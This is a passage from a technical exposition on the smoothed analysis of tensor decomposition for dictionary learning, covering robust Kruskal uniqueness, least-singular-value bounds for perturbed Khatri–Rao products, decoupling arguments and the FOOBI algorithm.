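A generic uniqueness theorem guarantees a single decomposition for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. The exceptions are usually solutions of a polynomial equation. For example, n atoms are dependent exactly when the determinant of the matrix they form is zero. The solutions of a polynomial equation have measure zero unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, so almost every dictionary with m ≥ n has Kruskal rank n. Kruskal's inequality then becomes 3n ≥ 2m + 2, so the limit is 3n/2 − 1 atoms for an order-3 tensor. By the same reasoning, A ⊙ A has independent columns for almost every dictionary of up to n(n + 1)/2 atoms. The pair of bases in 16 dimensions is one of the exceptions.

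Other generic theorems allow far more terms. Vijayaraghavan cites a limit of about n²/3 for order-3 tensors whose three factors are separate vectors. In 1,000 dimensions that is about 333,000 terms, compared with 1,499 under Kruskal's condition. Similar theorems cover independent component analysis.

All of these theorems assume that the learner has the exact tensor, which would take infinitely many samples. A dictionary drawn from a continuous distribution avoids the exceptional set with probability one, but it can still lie very close to it. The theorems give no upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn such a dictionary.

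### Two atoms at a small angle

Take two unit atoms in the plane at an angle θ, placed symmetrically about the first axis:

A_1 = (cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)), A_2 = (cos(θ/2), −sin(θ/2)).

For every angle θ strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, the three Kruskal ranks are all 2, so their sum meets the condition 6 ≥ 2 × 2 + 2. The tensor A_1 ⊗ A_1 ⊗ A_1 + A_2 ⊗ A_2 ⊗ A_2 therefore determines both atoms, however small θ is.

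The least singular value of the matrix with columns A_1 and A_2 is √(1 − cos θ), or about θ/√2 when θ is small. For the tensor squares A_1 ⊗ A_1 and A_2 ⊗ A_2 it is sin θ. At θ = 0.01 radians the two values are about 0.007 and 0.01.

Detecting that there are two atoms takes far more than the 10,000 or so samples suggested by the 0.01 difference between them. Each entry of a tensor estimated from N samples is off by about 1/√N, taking the atoms' weights to be one and assuming that other atoms or noise contribute to both coordinates. The second coordinates of the atoms have opposite signs, so they cancel in every entry of the tensor where the second coordinate appears once or three times. The two atoms therefore differ from a single atom along the first axis, with suitable weight, only in the three entries where the second coordinate appears twice. Those entries equal 2cos(θ/2)sin²(θ/2), which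 is about θ²/2, or 0.00005, so the error is smaller than the entries only when N is above about 400 million.

With 10,000 samples the error is 200 times as large as this. N must be well above 4/θ⁴, which is 400 million for θ = 0.01 and 4 trillion for θ = 0.001. The angle appears squared in Jennrich's algorithm for the same reason, since M_a = UD_aVᵀ contains the atoms on both sides. Flattening an order-5 tensor barely helps, because it raises the least singular value of M_a only from θ²/2 to about sin²θ, which lowers the threshold on N by a factor of four.

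Bhaskara and colleagues likewise object that decomposition algorithms that need the exact tensor would require too many samples in learning problems. Linear systems that have full rank for generic factors can still have a very large condition number.

### Three atoms that look like two

Noise can also hide the number of atoms. Let u and v be unit vectors at right angles, and let

T = u ⊗ u ⊗ v + u ⊗ v ⊗ u + v ⊗ u ⊗ u.

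This tensor has rank 3. One decomposition uses atoms along u + v, u − v and v, no two of them closer than 45 degrees. Now take a large number s and consider the tensor

s(u + v/s) ⊗ (u + v/s) ⊗ (u + v/s) − s(u ⊗ u ⊗ u).

It has only two terms, and multiplying out gives T plus corrections of size 1/s and 1/s². If u and v are the coordinate directions and s = 1,000, every entry is within 0.001 of the corresponding entry of T. A learner with that much sampling error could return two atoms 0.001 radians apart, with weights of about 1,000 and −1,000, instead of three well-separated ones. As s grows, the two-term tensors converge to T, so T has no best two-term approximation.

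The lengths of the two terms grow without limit as their sum approaches T, so a bound on the weights rules the sequence out. Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*, found a related effect in random tensors. Their condition number measures how far the terms move when the tensor changes slightly. For random tensors of rank 2, its expected value is infinite, but the expected value becomes finite if one tracks only the directions of the terms, which are what dictionary learning aims to recover.

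Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that Kruskal's condition also excludes such limits, so no sequence of tensors with fewer than m terms converges to a tensor that meets it. This remains true if the inequality in the condition falls short by one. Their theorem does not give a lower bound on the distance to tensors with fewer terms. For example, the tensor of the two atoms at θ = 0.01 meets the condition and lies within 0.0001 of a tensor with one term.

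### A version of Kruskal's theorem that tolerates noise

To get a quantitative theorem, we replace "linearly independent" with "far from linearly dependent". The robust Kruskal rank, Krank_τ(A), is the largest k such that every set of k columns has least singular value at least 1/τ. For the two atoms at θ = 0.01, it is 2 when τ ≥ 142 and 1 when 1 ≤ τ < 142. Requiring a large robust Kruskal rank resembles requiring the restricted isometry property, but it is a much weaker condition because it limits only how much A shrinks sparse vectors, and τ may be as large as a polynomial in n.

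Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, proved a robust version of Kruskal's theorem. Suppose the factors of an order-3 tensor T have bounded length and their robust Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2m + 2. Then any other decomposition into m terms of bounded length whose sum is within ε of T has factors within ε′ of the true ones, after reordering and rescaling. Here ε is ε′ divided by a polynomial in m, n, τ and the length bounds. Polynomially many samples therefore determine the factors approximately.

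Kruskal's original proof does not give this because it works down from the spans of large groups of columns to single columns, and with a noisy tensor each step multiplies the error by about τn. For n = 100, τ = 10 and 100 steps, the initial error would have to be below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan replace his induction with one that does not accumulate error.

Their result still has practical limits:

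- The algorithm that accompanies the theorem searches exhaustively, in time exponential in m², and Sivan's faster one needs the exact tensor.
- At order ℓ, the permitted error shrinks like (ε′/m) to the power 2^ℓ. With m = 100, ε′ = 0.1 and ℓ = 5, that factor alone is 10⁻⁹⁶. This is polynomial for fixed ℓ, but no data set could be large enough.
- The limit of 3n/2 − 1 atoms does not survive intact. *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods* (2020) points out that a robust Kruskal rank equal to the full dimension n forces τ to grow exponentially with n.

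The last limitation comes from the number of groups. Among 149 random atoms in 100 dimensions there are almost 10⁴⁰ groups of 100, and some of them are bound to be extremely close to dependent. Requiring independence only in groups of 0.9n atoms removes the problem for random dictionaries, because a group with 0.1n fewer atoms than dimensions is far less likely to be nearly dependent. The drawbacks are that the maximum number of atoms drops to about 1.35n and that τ is large, though it does not grow with n.

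### Why failures must be exponentially rare

For a random or randomly perturbed dictionary, the least singular value σ is random, so a lower bound on it can be guaranteed only with some probability. Suppose that σ ≥ γ holds with probability exactly 1 − √γ for each γ, and that the algorithm takes 1/σ steps. Then it takes more than S steps with probability 1/√S, which means over 10,000 steps for one dictionary in a hundred and over a million for one in a thousand. The expected number of steps is roughly the sum of 1/√S over all S, which is infinite. Vijayaraghavan gives this example to explain why a bound of this kind does not establish polynomial smoothed complexity.

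Square roots of this kind can easily arise because A ⊙ A contains squares of the atoms' coordinates, and the square of a standard Gaussian number falls below γ with probability about 0.8√γ.

Two random atoms in the plane are an even worse case. The angle θ between their lines is uniform between 0 and π/2, so it is below t with probability 2t/π. The threshold on the number of samples is below 20 for half of all pairs, but its expected value is infinite because 4/θ⁴ grows so fast as θ approaches 0.

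Nearly parallel random factors become rarer as the dimension grows. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions*, draw all factors with independent Gaussian entries. They prove that the expected condition number is infinite for tensors of size n_1 × n_2 × 2 and give strong evidence that it is finite when every dimension is at least 3. A single pair of factors has the same threshold. In n dimensions, the probability that the angle θ between them is below a small t is of order t^(n−1), so the expected value of 1/θ is infinite for n = 2 and finite for n ≥ 3. For any fixed small t, this probability is exponentially small in n.

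A dictionary of thousands of atoms can come close to linear dependence in many ways besides having two nearly parallel atoms, and a theorem has to bound the probability that any of them occurs. Bhaskara and colleagues remark that it is fairly straightforward to show that σ is at least a fixed power of δ/n with probability 1 − δ. That bound is enough if a 1% risk of failure is acceptable. But dividing the failure probability by some factor multiplies the running time by a power of that factor, and the risk matters because the dictionary is perturbed only once, so a learner with a bad instance cannot draw another. Their smoothed analysis therefore aims for, and achieves, a lower bound on σ that stays inverse polynomial in n while the probability of failure becomes exponentially small.

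## Why a small random perturbation makes the tensor method stable

Jennrich's algorithm is unstable on a flattened tensor when the least singular value of A ⊙ A is near zero, and that value can be exactly zero even for well-separated atoms. Perturbing every atom by a small random amount raises this value above an inverse polynomial in n with overwhelming probability.

### Four atoms in a plane

Let e_1, e_2 and e_3 be the coordinate directions in three dimensions, and take

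A_1 = e_1, A_2 = e_2, A_3 = (e_1 + e_2)/√2, A_4 = (e_1 − e_2)/√2.

All four atoms lie in the plane of the first two axes, and the closest lines are 45 degrees apart. Their tensor squares, written as matrices on that plane, are

[1 0; 0 0], [0 0; 0 1], [1/2 1/2; 1/2 1/2] and [1/2 −1/2; −1/2 1/2].

The matrices for A_1 and A_2 add up to the identity, and so do those for A_3 and A_4. Hence

A_1A_1ᵀ + A_2A_2ᵀ − A_3A_3ᵀ − A_4A_4ᵀ = 0,

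and the least singular value of A ⊙ A is zero. This is a small version of the two orthogonal bases in 16 dimensions, except that here the order-5 tensor does not even determine the atoms. A symmetric order-5 tensor on a plane has six distinct entries, whereas four atoms with unknown weights have eight free parameters. Infinitely many sets of four weighted atoms therefore produce the same tensor.

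Symmetric 3 × 3 matrices form a space of dimension six, which has room for four independent tensor squares. Noise within the plane cannot use that room, because the symmetric matrices on a plane have dimension only three. So move each atom along the third axis instead, to Ã_i = A_i + ρg_ie_3, where the g_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Multiplying out gives

Ã_iÃ_iᵀ = A_iA_iᵀ + ρg_i(A_ie_3ᵀ + e_3A_iᵀ) + ρ²g_i²e_3e_3ᵀ.

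In the combination with signs (+, +, −, −), the terms A_iA_iᵀ cancel as before. What remains is

ρ(we_3ᵀ + e_3wᵀ) + ρ²(g_1² + g_2² − g_3² − g_4²)e_3e_3ᵀ,

where w = g_1A_1 + g_2A_2 − g_3A_3 − g_4A_4. The old relation now fails by about √2ρ|w|.

Singular values are defined using weight vectors of length one, so the weights should be (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2), which halves the result to ρ|w|/√2. The other singular values of A ⊙ A were 1, 1 and √2 before the atoms moved and barely change, so the least singular value is about ρ|w|/√2. For example, with ρ = 0.1 and g = (1, −1, 1/2, 0), |w| is 1.5 and the least singular value rises from 0 to about 0.106.

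The vector w is zero only if the four moved atoms still lie in one plane, which happens with probability zero. It is rarely close to zero. The leading term ρ|w|/√2 falls below tρ with probability 1 − exp(−t²/2), which is about 1 in 20,000 for t = 0.01. In three dimensions, the chance of failure shrinks only like t², but the general theorem gives a bound that is exponentially small in n.

### The theorem for many atoms

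Let Ũ^(1), …, Ũ^(ℓ) be ρ-perturbations of any ℓ matrices of size n × m, so that every entry carries noise of variance ρ²/n. Vijayaraghavan states the following bound. If m ≤ (1 − δ)n^ℓ, then the least singular value of Ũ^(1) ⊙ … ⊙ Ũ^(ℓ) is at least

c(ρ/n)^ℓ,

except with probability at most m·exp(−c′δn). The constants c and c′ depend only on ℓ.

The power of ρ cannot be lower than ℓ in general. For ℓ = 2, suppose that the adversary makes every atom equal to the same unit vector a, so that Ã_i = a + ρh_i, where h_i is the scaled noise. The tensor square of Ã_i is then

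a ⊗ a + ρ(a ⊗ h_i + h_i ⊗ a) + ρ²h_i ⊗ h_i.

Whenever m ≥ n + 2, some non-zero weights add up to zero and also make the weighted sum of the h_i zero, because these are only n + 1 linear conditions. With such weights, the terms of order 1 and order ρ cancel, leaving only the terms of order ρ². With many more than n copies of the atom, the least singular value is therefore at most about ρ².

Combined with Jennrich's algorithm, the bound guarantees that every term of a tensor of any fixed order ℓ can be recovered to within ε. The tensor can have up to n^⌊(ℓ−1)/2⌋/2 terms, which is n²/2 for order 5. The probability of failure is exponentially small in n.

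Bhaskara and colleagues proved the original version in 2013 with much weaker exponents. The stronger exponents come from a proof by Anari, Daskalakis and colleagues in *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (2018).

| | Original bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Least singular value of the ℓ-fold product | (ρ/n)^(3^ℓ) | c(ρ/n)^ℓ |
| Failure probability | exp(−Cn^(1/3^ℓ)) | m·exp(−c′δn) |
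| Error allowed in each entry of an order-ℓ tensor | ε(ρ/n)^(3^ℓ) | ε(ρ/n)^O(ℓ) |
| Running time for an order-ℓ tensor | n^O(3^ℓ) | (n/ρ)^O(ℓ) |

For n = 100, ρ = 0.1 and ℓ = 2, the original bound on the least singular value is 10⁻²⁷ and the improved one is 10⁻⁶, up to the constant. The original failure probability is exponentially small only in a formal sense. For an order-5 tensor it involves n^(1/243), which reaches 10 only when n is 10²⁴³. (For a product of two matrices, the 2013 paper has a separate and much better bound of exp(−√n).)

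### Reducing the problem to one column

Write M for the noisy Khatri–Rao product and M_1, …, M_m for its columns. Let d be the leave-one-out distance, which is the smallest distance from any column to the span of the others. Then

d/√m ≤ σ ≤ d,

where σ is the least singular value. To prove the lower bound, take a unit vector c with ‖Mc‖ = σ. At least one of its m entries, say c_i, has magnitude 1/√m or more. Dividing Mc by c_i gives M_i plus a combination of the other columns, and the length of that vector is at least d. So σ ≥ |c_i|d ≥ d/√m. For the upper bound, take the column closest to the span of the others and subtract its nearest point in that span. The weights of this combination include a 1, so they have length at least one, while the combination itself has length d.

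The four atoms meet the lower bound to leading order. All the weights in their relation have magnitude 1/2 = 1/√4, and each column lies about 2σ from the span of the other three.

The noise in M_i is independent of the noise in the other columns, so the proof can hold those columns fixed. Their span has dimension at most m − 1. The orthogonal complement W of this span has dimension at least δn^ℓ, and the distance from M_i to the span equals the length of the projection of M_i onto W. The rest of the proof uses only the dimension of W.

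The theorem then follows from a lemma about a single perturbed rank-one tensor. Let W be any subspace of dimension at least δn^ℓ. For any vectors x_1, …, x_ℓ, the projection of x̃_1 ⊗ … ⊗ x̃_ℓ onto W has length at least c(ρ/n)^ℓ, except with probability exp(−c′δn). A union bound over the m columns gives the factor m in the theorem.

In their 2018 paper on decoupling, Bhaskara and colleagues show that W must have dimension proportional to n^ℓ for the failure probability to be exponentially small in n, even when there is only one column. For example, let ℓ = 2, view the tensors as n × n matrices, and let W consist of the matrices that are zero outside the first q rows. The projection of x̃ỹᵀ onto W is short whenever the first q coordinates of x̃ are all small. The probability of this falls exponentially in q, so it is exponentially small in n only if q is proportional to n, which makes the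 dimension of W, qn, proportional to n².

### Many independent chances

For ℓ = 1, W is a subspace of n-dimensional vectors, and the lemma concerns one noisy vector x̃. The proof finds many vectors in W and shows that x̃ is unlikely to be almost orthogonal to all of them.

1. Pick any non-zero v_1 in W and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 in magnitude. Call the position of that entry its pivot.
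2. Pick a non-zero v_2 in W that is zero at the pivot of v_1, and scale it in the same way. Then pick v_3 to be zero at both earlier pivots, and so on. Each requirement lowers the available dimension by at most one, so the process yields r = dim W vectors.
3. Reveal the coordinates of x̃ at all positions that are not pivots, and then reveal the pivots in reverse order, from the last to the first.
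4. When the pivot of v_j is about to appear, everything else that affects ⟨v_j, x̃⟩ is already known, because v_j is zero at the pivots still hidden. So ⟨v_j, x̃⟩ is close to zero only if one Gaussian number lands in one short interval. For an interval of 0.67 standard deviations on each side, that has probability at most 1/2.
5. All r inner products are therefore smaller than 0.67ρ/√n in magnitude with probability at most 2^(−r).

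The entries of each v_j are at most 1, so its length is at most √n. If one inner product has size 0.67ρ/√n, the projection has length at least 0.67ρ/n.

The pivot argument extends to ℓ = 2, where the noise enters through the products x̃_aỹ_b. For ℓ = 1, an orthonormal basis of W would be simpler, since the inner products of Gaussian noise with orthonormal vectors are independent. That argument does not extend to ℓ = 2, because the n² products depend on only 2n noisy numbers.

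For ℓ = 2, W is a space of n × n matrices with dimension at least δn². Steps 1 and 2, applied to these matrices as vectors of length n², produce at least δn² pivots. Since there are n rows, some row contains at least δn of them. We keep the matrices whose pivots lie in that row, restrict W to the matrices that are zero on that row, and repeat. Each restriction lowers the dimension by at most n, so after δn/2 rounds we have selected δn/2 rows, each with at least δn/2 pivots. Every matrix selected for a later row is zero on all the earlier rows.

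We now reveal the noise in two stages, starting with ỹ. The i-th rows of the matrices M selected for row i have exactly the pivot structure of the one-dimensional argument. So with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δn/2), at least one of these matrices gives a vector Mỹ whose i-th entry is at least 0.67ρ/√n in magnitude. We keep one such vector.

Each selected row i now has a vector with an entry of at least 0.67ρ/√n at position i and zeros at the positions of all earlier selected rows. This is the same pivot structure as before, with smaller pivots. Revealing x̃ then gives some x̃ᵀMỹ of magnitude at least (0.67ρ/√n)², again except with probability 2^(−δn/2). Since M has n² entries of at most 1, its length is at most n, and the projection onto W therefore has length at least (0.67ρ/n)².

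For larger ℓ, Anari and colleagues arrange the pivots in a tree of height ℓ, which they call an echelon tree after the echelon form in Gaussian elimination. Revealing one factor removes one level of the tree and multiplies the pivots by another quantity of order ρ/√n.

The numbers show how lopsided the result is. For n = 1,000, m = 500,000 and ℓ = 2, δ is 1/2, so there are 250 rows with 250 pivots each. The total probability of failure is below 10⁻⁶⁷. But with ρ = 0.1 the guaranteed projection is only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by √m, as the leave-one-out step requires, leaves 6 × 10⁻¹² for the least singular value. (The bound c(ρ/n)^ℓ omits this factor of √m, while the 2018 paper on decoupling keeps it.)

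If the least singular value were that small, the matrices M_a and M_b in Jennrich's algorithm would contain signals of size 4 × 10⁻²³, and estimating them would take around 10⁴⁵ samples. The repeated-atom example only shows that the value can be as low as about ρ², which is 0.01 here. Vijayaraghavan remarks that the exponent in the failure probability is tight but that the right power of n in the singular value bound is unclear, so much of the gap may come from the proof. The theorem separates polynomial from exponential complexity but does not give a usable sample size.

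### Noise that flips bits

The only property of the Gaussian noise that the argument uses is that each coordinate, given all the others, is unlikely to land in any particular short interval. Anari and colleagues assume this property directly, requiring that each coordinate, given all the others, fall within s of any fixed number with probability at most p. If m ≤ (cn)^ℓ for some constant c below 1, the least singular value is then at least (s/n)^ℓ, except with probability n^(2ℓ)p^((1−c)n).

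The assumption covers noise that takes only a few values. For example, suppose an adversary chooses vectors of zeros and ones, and each bit is then flipped independently with probability q ≤ 1/2. An open interval of length 1 contains at most one of the numbers 0 and 1, so the assumption holds with s = 1/2 and p = 1 − q.

The motivation comes from neuroscience. An assembly is a large set of neurons that fire together when a person perceives or thinks of a particular thing. In one experiment, some neurons that had responded to, say, the Eiffel Tower but not Barack Obama began to respond to both after the person saw a picture that combined them. Overlaps between assemblies thus seem to record associations between concepts. Can one reconstruct the whole pattern of overlaps from measurements of a few assemblies at a time?

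Given n assemblies, we can group the neurons into classes whose members belong to exactly the same assemblies. These classes are the non-empty regions of a Venn diagram of n sets. We represent each class by a vector of n bits, with a 1 for every assembly that contains it. We then sum the ℓ-fold tensor powers of these vectors, each weighted by the number of neurons in its class. The entry at position (i_1, …, i_ℓ) of the resulting tensor is the size of the intersection of assemblies i_1, …, i_ℓ. Decomposing this tensor of intersection sizes recovers the Venn diagram. An approximate decomposition is enough, because rounding the estimated bits to 0 or 1 makes the answer exact.

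Without noise, the task can be impossible because different diagrams can have the same small intersections. Bit flips make it possible once q is of order log n/n, which changes about log n memberships for each class of neurons. Anari and colleagues call this a very small fraction of the assemblies, but it is not so small at moderate sizes. With ℓ = 2, n = 1,000 coordinates per factor and m = n²/2, the failure bound n⁴(1 − q)^((1−c)n) drops below 1 only when q exceeds about 9%.

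The proof also gives better exponents for Gaussian noise, which are listed in the improved column of the table. It needs independent noise in each of the ℓ factors, so it does not apply directly to a dictionary.

### The same atom in every factor

In the Khatri–Rao product of a perturbed dictionary with itself, each column Ã_i ⊗ Ã_i contains the same noise twice. The two-stage argument therefore fails, because revealing ỹ also reveals x̃.

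One remedy is to split the coordinates into ℓ blocks and use the first block of Ã_i as the first factor, the second block as the second factor, and so on. The noise in different blocks is independent. The products of entries from different blocks are also entries of the full tensor power, so if the columns are linearly independent on these entries, they are linearly independent on the whole. Bhaskara and colleagues introduced this trick in 2013, and Anari and colleagues use it too. It reduces the maximum number of atoms by a factor that grows exponentially with ℓ. For ℓ = 2, each block has n/2 coordinates, so the limit is n²/4 atoms instead of n(n + 1)/2. In 1,000 dimensions, that is 250,000 instead of 500,500 for ℓ = 2, and about 37 million instead of 167 million for ℓ = 3.

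The 2018 paper on decoupling removes this loss. Decoupling replaces an expression that uses one random vector several times with a related expression in independent random vectors. Probabilists mostly use it to show that a random quantity is rarely too large, but the paper uses it to show that one is rarely too small. For ℓ = 2, an argument of this kind takes only a few lines.

1. Let W be a subspace of the symmetric n × n matrices, and let p be the probability that the projection of x̃x̃ᵀ onto W is shorter than ε.
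2. Split the noise in x̃ into two independent halves, g + h, each with variance ρ²/(2n) per coordinate. Draw a fresh copy h′ of the second half, and set x̃ = x + g + h and x̃′ = x + g + h′.
3. Given g, the vectors x̃ and x̃′ are independent and have the same distribution. The probability that both projections are shorter than ε is therefore the average over g of a squared probability, which is at least p².
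4. If both projections are shorter than ε, the projection of x̃x̃ᵀ − x̃′x̃′ᵀ is shorter than 2ε.
5. With u = x̃ − x̃′ and v = x̃ + x̃′, that difference equals (uvᵀ + vuᵀ)/2. On a space of symmetric matrices it has the same projection as uvᵀ.
6. The noise in u is h − h′ and the noise in v is 2g + h + h′. These are independent, because the sum and the difference of two independent Gaussians with the same variance are independent.

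The lemma for independent factors therefore applies to uvᵀ and bounds p² by a number exponentially small in n, so p is also exponentially small, with half the exponent. Higher powers need more rounds and a more delicate inequality, but the result is similar.

The result covers m up to (1 − δ) times the dimension of the symmetric tensors of order ℓ. For A ⊙ A, that is nearly all of the n(n + 1)/2 atoms that generic uniqueness allows. The least singular value is at least a constant times (ρ/n)²/√m, except with probability m·exp(−c′δn). So with high probability, a perturbed dictionary of almost half a million atoms in 1,000 dimensions has a stable flattened tensor, whatever dictionary the adversary chose. The learner must still be able to estimate that tensor, and the cumulant formula guarantees this only when the coefficients are independent.

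The factor n in the exponent comes from the decoupling argument, which effectively tests a number of polynomials proportional to n^ℓ at once. Applying the standard Carbery–Wright inequality directly would not have been enough, because it limits how often a single polynomial in Gaussian variables comes close to a given value. For degree ℓ, it bounds the chance of landing within ε of that value by a multiple of ε^(1/ℓ). Bounds of this kind, such as the square-root bound for ℓ = 2, fail to give a finite expected running time.

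The same paper treats matrices in which one noisy vector appears in several columns. Suppose every column has the form ã_i ⊗ ã_j for some pair (i, j). The columns are still robustly independent if there are fewer than about n²/4 of them and each shares a factor in the same position with at most a small multiple of n others.

### Combinations that pool their noise

The leave-one-out argument fails when columns share too much noise, because fixing the other columns then fixes the remaining one too. *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues, 2024) develops a method that treats all weight vectors c together instead of one column at a time.

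The classical way to show that, for every unit vector c, ‖Mc‖ is not small uses a net, a finite set of unit vectors that comes close to every unit vector. One proves the bound for each vector in the net, adds up the failure probabilities, and extends the bound to all other vectors because they are close to vectors in the net. This fails for A ⊙ A because the net is too large relative to the worst failure probability. With n = 1,000 and m = 250,000, a net needs at least about e^250,000 vectors. But if c puts all its weight on one column, ‖Mc‖ depends on only about 1,000 noisy numbers, and the failure probability cannot be much smaller than e^(−1,000).

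Most vectors c are less concentrated than this. If c has k large entries, the noise in k columns contributes to Mc. For a product of two independently perturbed matrices, Mc is the matrix c_1ũ_1ṽ_1ᵀ + … + c_mũ_mṽ_mᵀ, which depends linearly on the noise in the ũ_i once the ṽ_i are fixed. If k ≤ n and the relevant ṽ_i are far enough from dependent, that noise moves the matrix in about kn separate directions. The probability that the sum nearly cancels in all of these directions is about e^(−kn), up to a constant in the exponent. A net for vectors with only k non-zero entries is also much smaller than a net for all vectors, so the sum of the failure probabilities stays small for every k.

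Besides its k large entries, c may have many slightly smaller entries that together could cancel the large ones. The method therefore also counts the entries above a much lower threshold. If the count has grown by less than a factor of m^β, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, the net includes those entries too, and the entries below the lower threshold are too small to matter. If the count has grown by more, the method moves on to the lower threshold and starts again. This can happen at most about 1/β times, because the count cannot exceed m. For products of two matrices, β is 1/2, so a couple of thresholds are enough. The resulting family of nets is called hierarchical.

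This gives a new proof that the Khatri–Rao product of two independently perturbed matrices is stable for m up to a constant times n². The failure probability matches that of Anari and colleagues, but neither the constant nor the polynomial in the singular value bound is specified.

The 2024 paper has a second tool, for matrices whose columns come from applying a fixed linear map to all the symmetrised products of the vectors ũ_1, …, ũ_m, including products of different vectors. Bhaskara and colleagues presented the paper at STOC, a theory conference, in June 2024. The current preprint, dated 17 November 2026 and with two additional authors, corrects several errors.

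The main repair is to the theorem behind this second tool. Its earlier proof had errors in one lemma and in a decoupling step for products of more than two vectors. Bhaskara and colleagues now give a shorter proof that avoids both steps. For products of two vectors, the proof is as follows.

1. Choose a unit vector z and use its entries as weights to add up the ũ_i. The result, Ũz, is itself a perturbed vector, and the matrix maps z ⊗ z to the image of Ũz ⊗ Ũz under the fixed linear map.
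2. The proof has to show that this image lies far from the images of all symmetric tensors orthogonal to z ⊗ z. Those images share noise with Ũz.
3. Replace them by a larger subspace, the images of all products of two vectors in which one factor is a combination of the ũ_i with weights orthogonal to z. The larger subspace no longer depends on the noise in Ũz, because Gaussian noise in orthogonal directions is independent.
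4. The larger subspace has dimension at most (m − 1)n. If m is a small enough multiple of n, that is only a small part of the range of the linear map, and the 2018 lemma on symmetric powers finishes the argument.
5. Repeat this for a finite set of vectors z whose tensor squares span all the symmetric tensors.

Two applications that depend on the repaired theorem remain valid in the corrected version. One certifies that a perturbed space of matrices stays away from every matrix of rank one, a question that arises in the study of quantum entanglement. The other is subspace clustering, which sorts data points by the hidden subspaces they come from. For this problem, the theorem settles two conjectures that an earlier algorithm's guarantee had assumed.

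A third application has been withdrawn. It was a smoothed guarantee for an algorithm by Bafna, Hsieh, Kothari and Xu that breaks a polynomial into a sum of cubes of quadratic polynomials. The guarantee needs lower bounds on the least singular values of three matrices. Two of these bounds still hold, but the proof of the third was wrong, and it is unclear whether that bound is true as stated. The algorithm's original guarantee for fully random quadratics, which tolerates inverse polynomial noise, still holds. For perturbed quadratics, Bafna and colleagues proved only that the algorithm tolerates inverse exponential noise.

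None of this affects the dictionary learner, because the bound for A ⊙ A relies on the echelon argument of Anari and colleagues and the 2018 decoupling step, and neither uses the 2024 results.

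## Recovering more atoms from lower-order moments

Random perturbations make A ⊙ A well conditioned for nearly n²/2 atoms, but Jennrich's algorithm can use this only if the tensor has order 5 or more. Each extra order multiplies the number of entries by n, so for n = 1,000 the tensor has 10¹² entries at order 4 and 10¹⁸ at order 6.

Higher-order moments also take more samples to estimate. The fourth moment, written as an n² × n² matrix, is the average of (y ⊗ y)(y ⊗ y)ᵀ. Each sample contributes a rank-one matrix, so an estimate from N samples has rank at most N, while the true matrix usually has rank n(n + 1)/2. An accurate estimate in 1,000 dimensions therefore needs at least about 500,000 samples. The same argument for the sixth moment gives about 167 million. If the coefficients are symmetric about zero, the fifth cumulant is zero, so the learner has to choose between orders 4 and 6.

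Flattening gives no advantage at order 4. Splitting four indices into three groups gives the factors A ⊙ A, A and A. Jennrich's algorithm needs two factors with linearly independent columns, and at least one of them must be A, so the limit stays at n atoms.

### The FOOBI algorithm

Grouping the four indices into pairs gives a matrix, which brings back the rotation problem. Jean-François Cardoso found a way around this in 1991, and in 2007 Lieven De Lathauwer, Joséphine Castaing and Cardoso developed it into an algorithm called FOOBI (fourth-order-only blind identification). It works because each vector A_i ⊗ A_i, arranged as an n × n matrix, has rank one, whereas linear combinations of these matrices usually do not.

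The test for rank one is a map Φ that takes two n × n matrices X and Y to a four-index array with entries

Φ(X, Y)_{abcd} = X_ab Y_cd − X_ad Y_cb + Y_ab X_cd − Y_ad X_cb.

Setting Y = X gives 2(X_ab X_cd − X_ad X_cb), which is twice a 2 × 2 minor of X. These minors all vanish exactly when X has rank at most one. Φ is also bilinear in X and Y.

Assume that all the weights κ_i are positive, which holds for the ±1 coefficients above when each is active less than a third of the time. FOOBI then works as follows.

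1. Arrange the fourth cumulant as an n² × n² matrix. It equals UUᵀ, where column i of U is √κ_i A_i ⊗ A_i.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix that have non-zero eigenvalues, and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. They form a matrix H with HHᵀ = UUᵀ. If the columns of U are independent, there are m eigenvectors, and U = HQ for an unknown m × m orthogonal matrix Q.
3. Arrange the columns of H as n × n matrices H_1, …, H_m and compute Φ(H_i, H_j) for every pair.
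4. Find all symmetric m × m matrices W for which the sum of W_ij Φ(H_i, H_j) over all i and j is zero. This is a linear system.
5. Pick a random solution W and compute its eigenvectors. They are the columns of Q.
6. Compute U = HQ. Each column, arranged as an n × n matrix, is a multiple of A_iA_iᵀ, which gives the atom up to sign.

The linear system comes from the fact that the columns of U have rank one. If q is a column of Q, then q_1H_1 + … + q_mH_m is a column of U, so Φ maps it to zero. Expanding this gives that the sum of q_iq_jΦ(H_i, H_j) over all i and j is zero. These equations are quadratic in q and hard to solve directly. Replacing each product q_iq_j with a free unknown W_ij makes them linear, and each column q of Q then gives a solution W = qqᵀ.

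Any weighted sum of these solutions is also a solution, and its eigenvectors are the columns of Q. The algorithm works if there are no other solutions. Substituting H = UQᵀ turns the system into

Σ_{s,t} (q_sᵀWq_t) Φ(U_s, U_t) = 0,

where U_s is column s of U. The terms with s = t vanish because U_s has rank one. If the arrays Φ(U_s, U_t) for s < t are linearly independent, then q_sᵀWq_t must be zero whenever s ≠ t, and every solution has the required form.

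FOOBI therefore requires two matrices to be well conditioned. The first is A ⊙ A, which must be well conditioned for step 2 to find the right subspace. The second is the pair matrix, whose columns are the arrays Φ(A_s ⊗ A_s, A_t ⊗ A_t), one for each pair of atoms. It must be well conditioned for step 4 to have no spurious solutions.

### Four atoms in three dimensions

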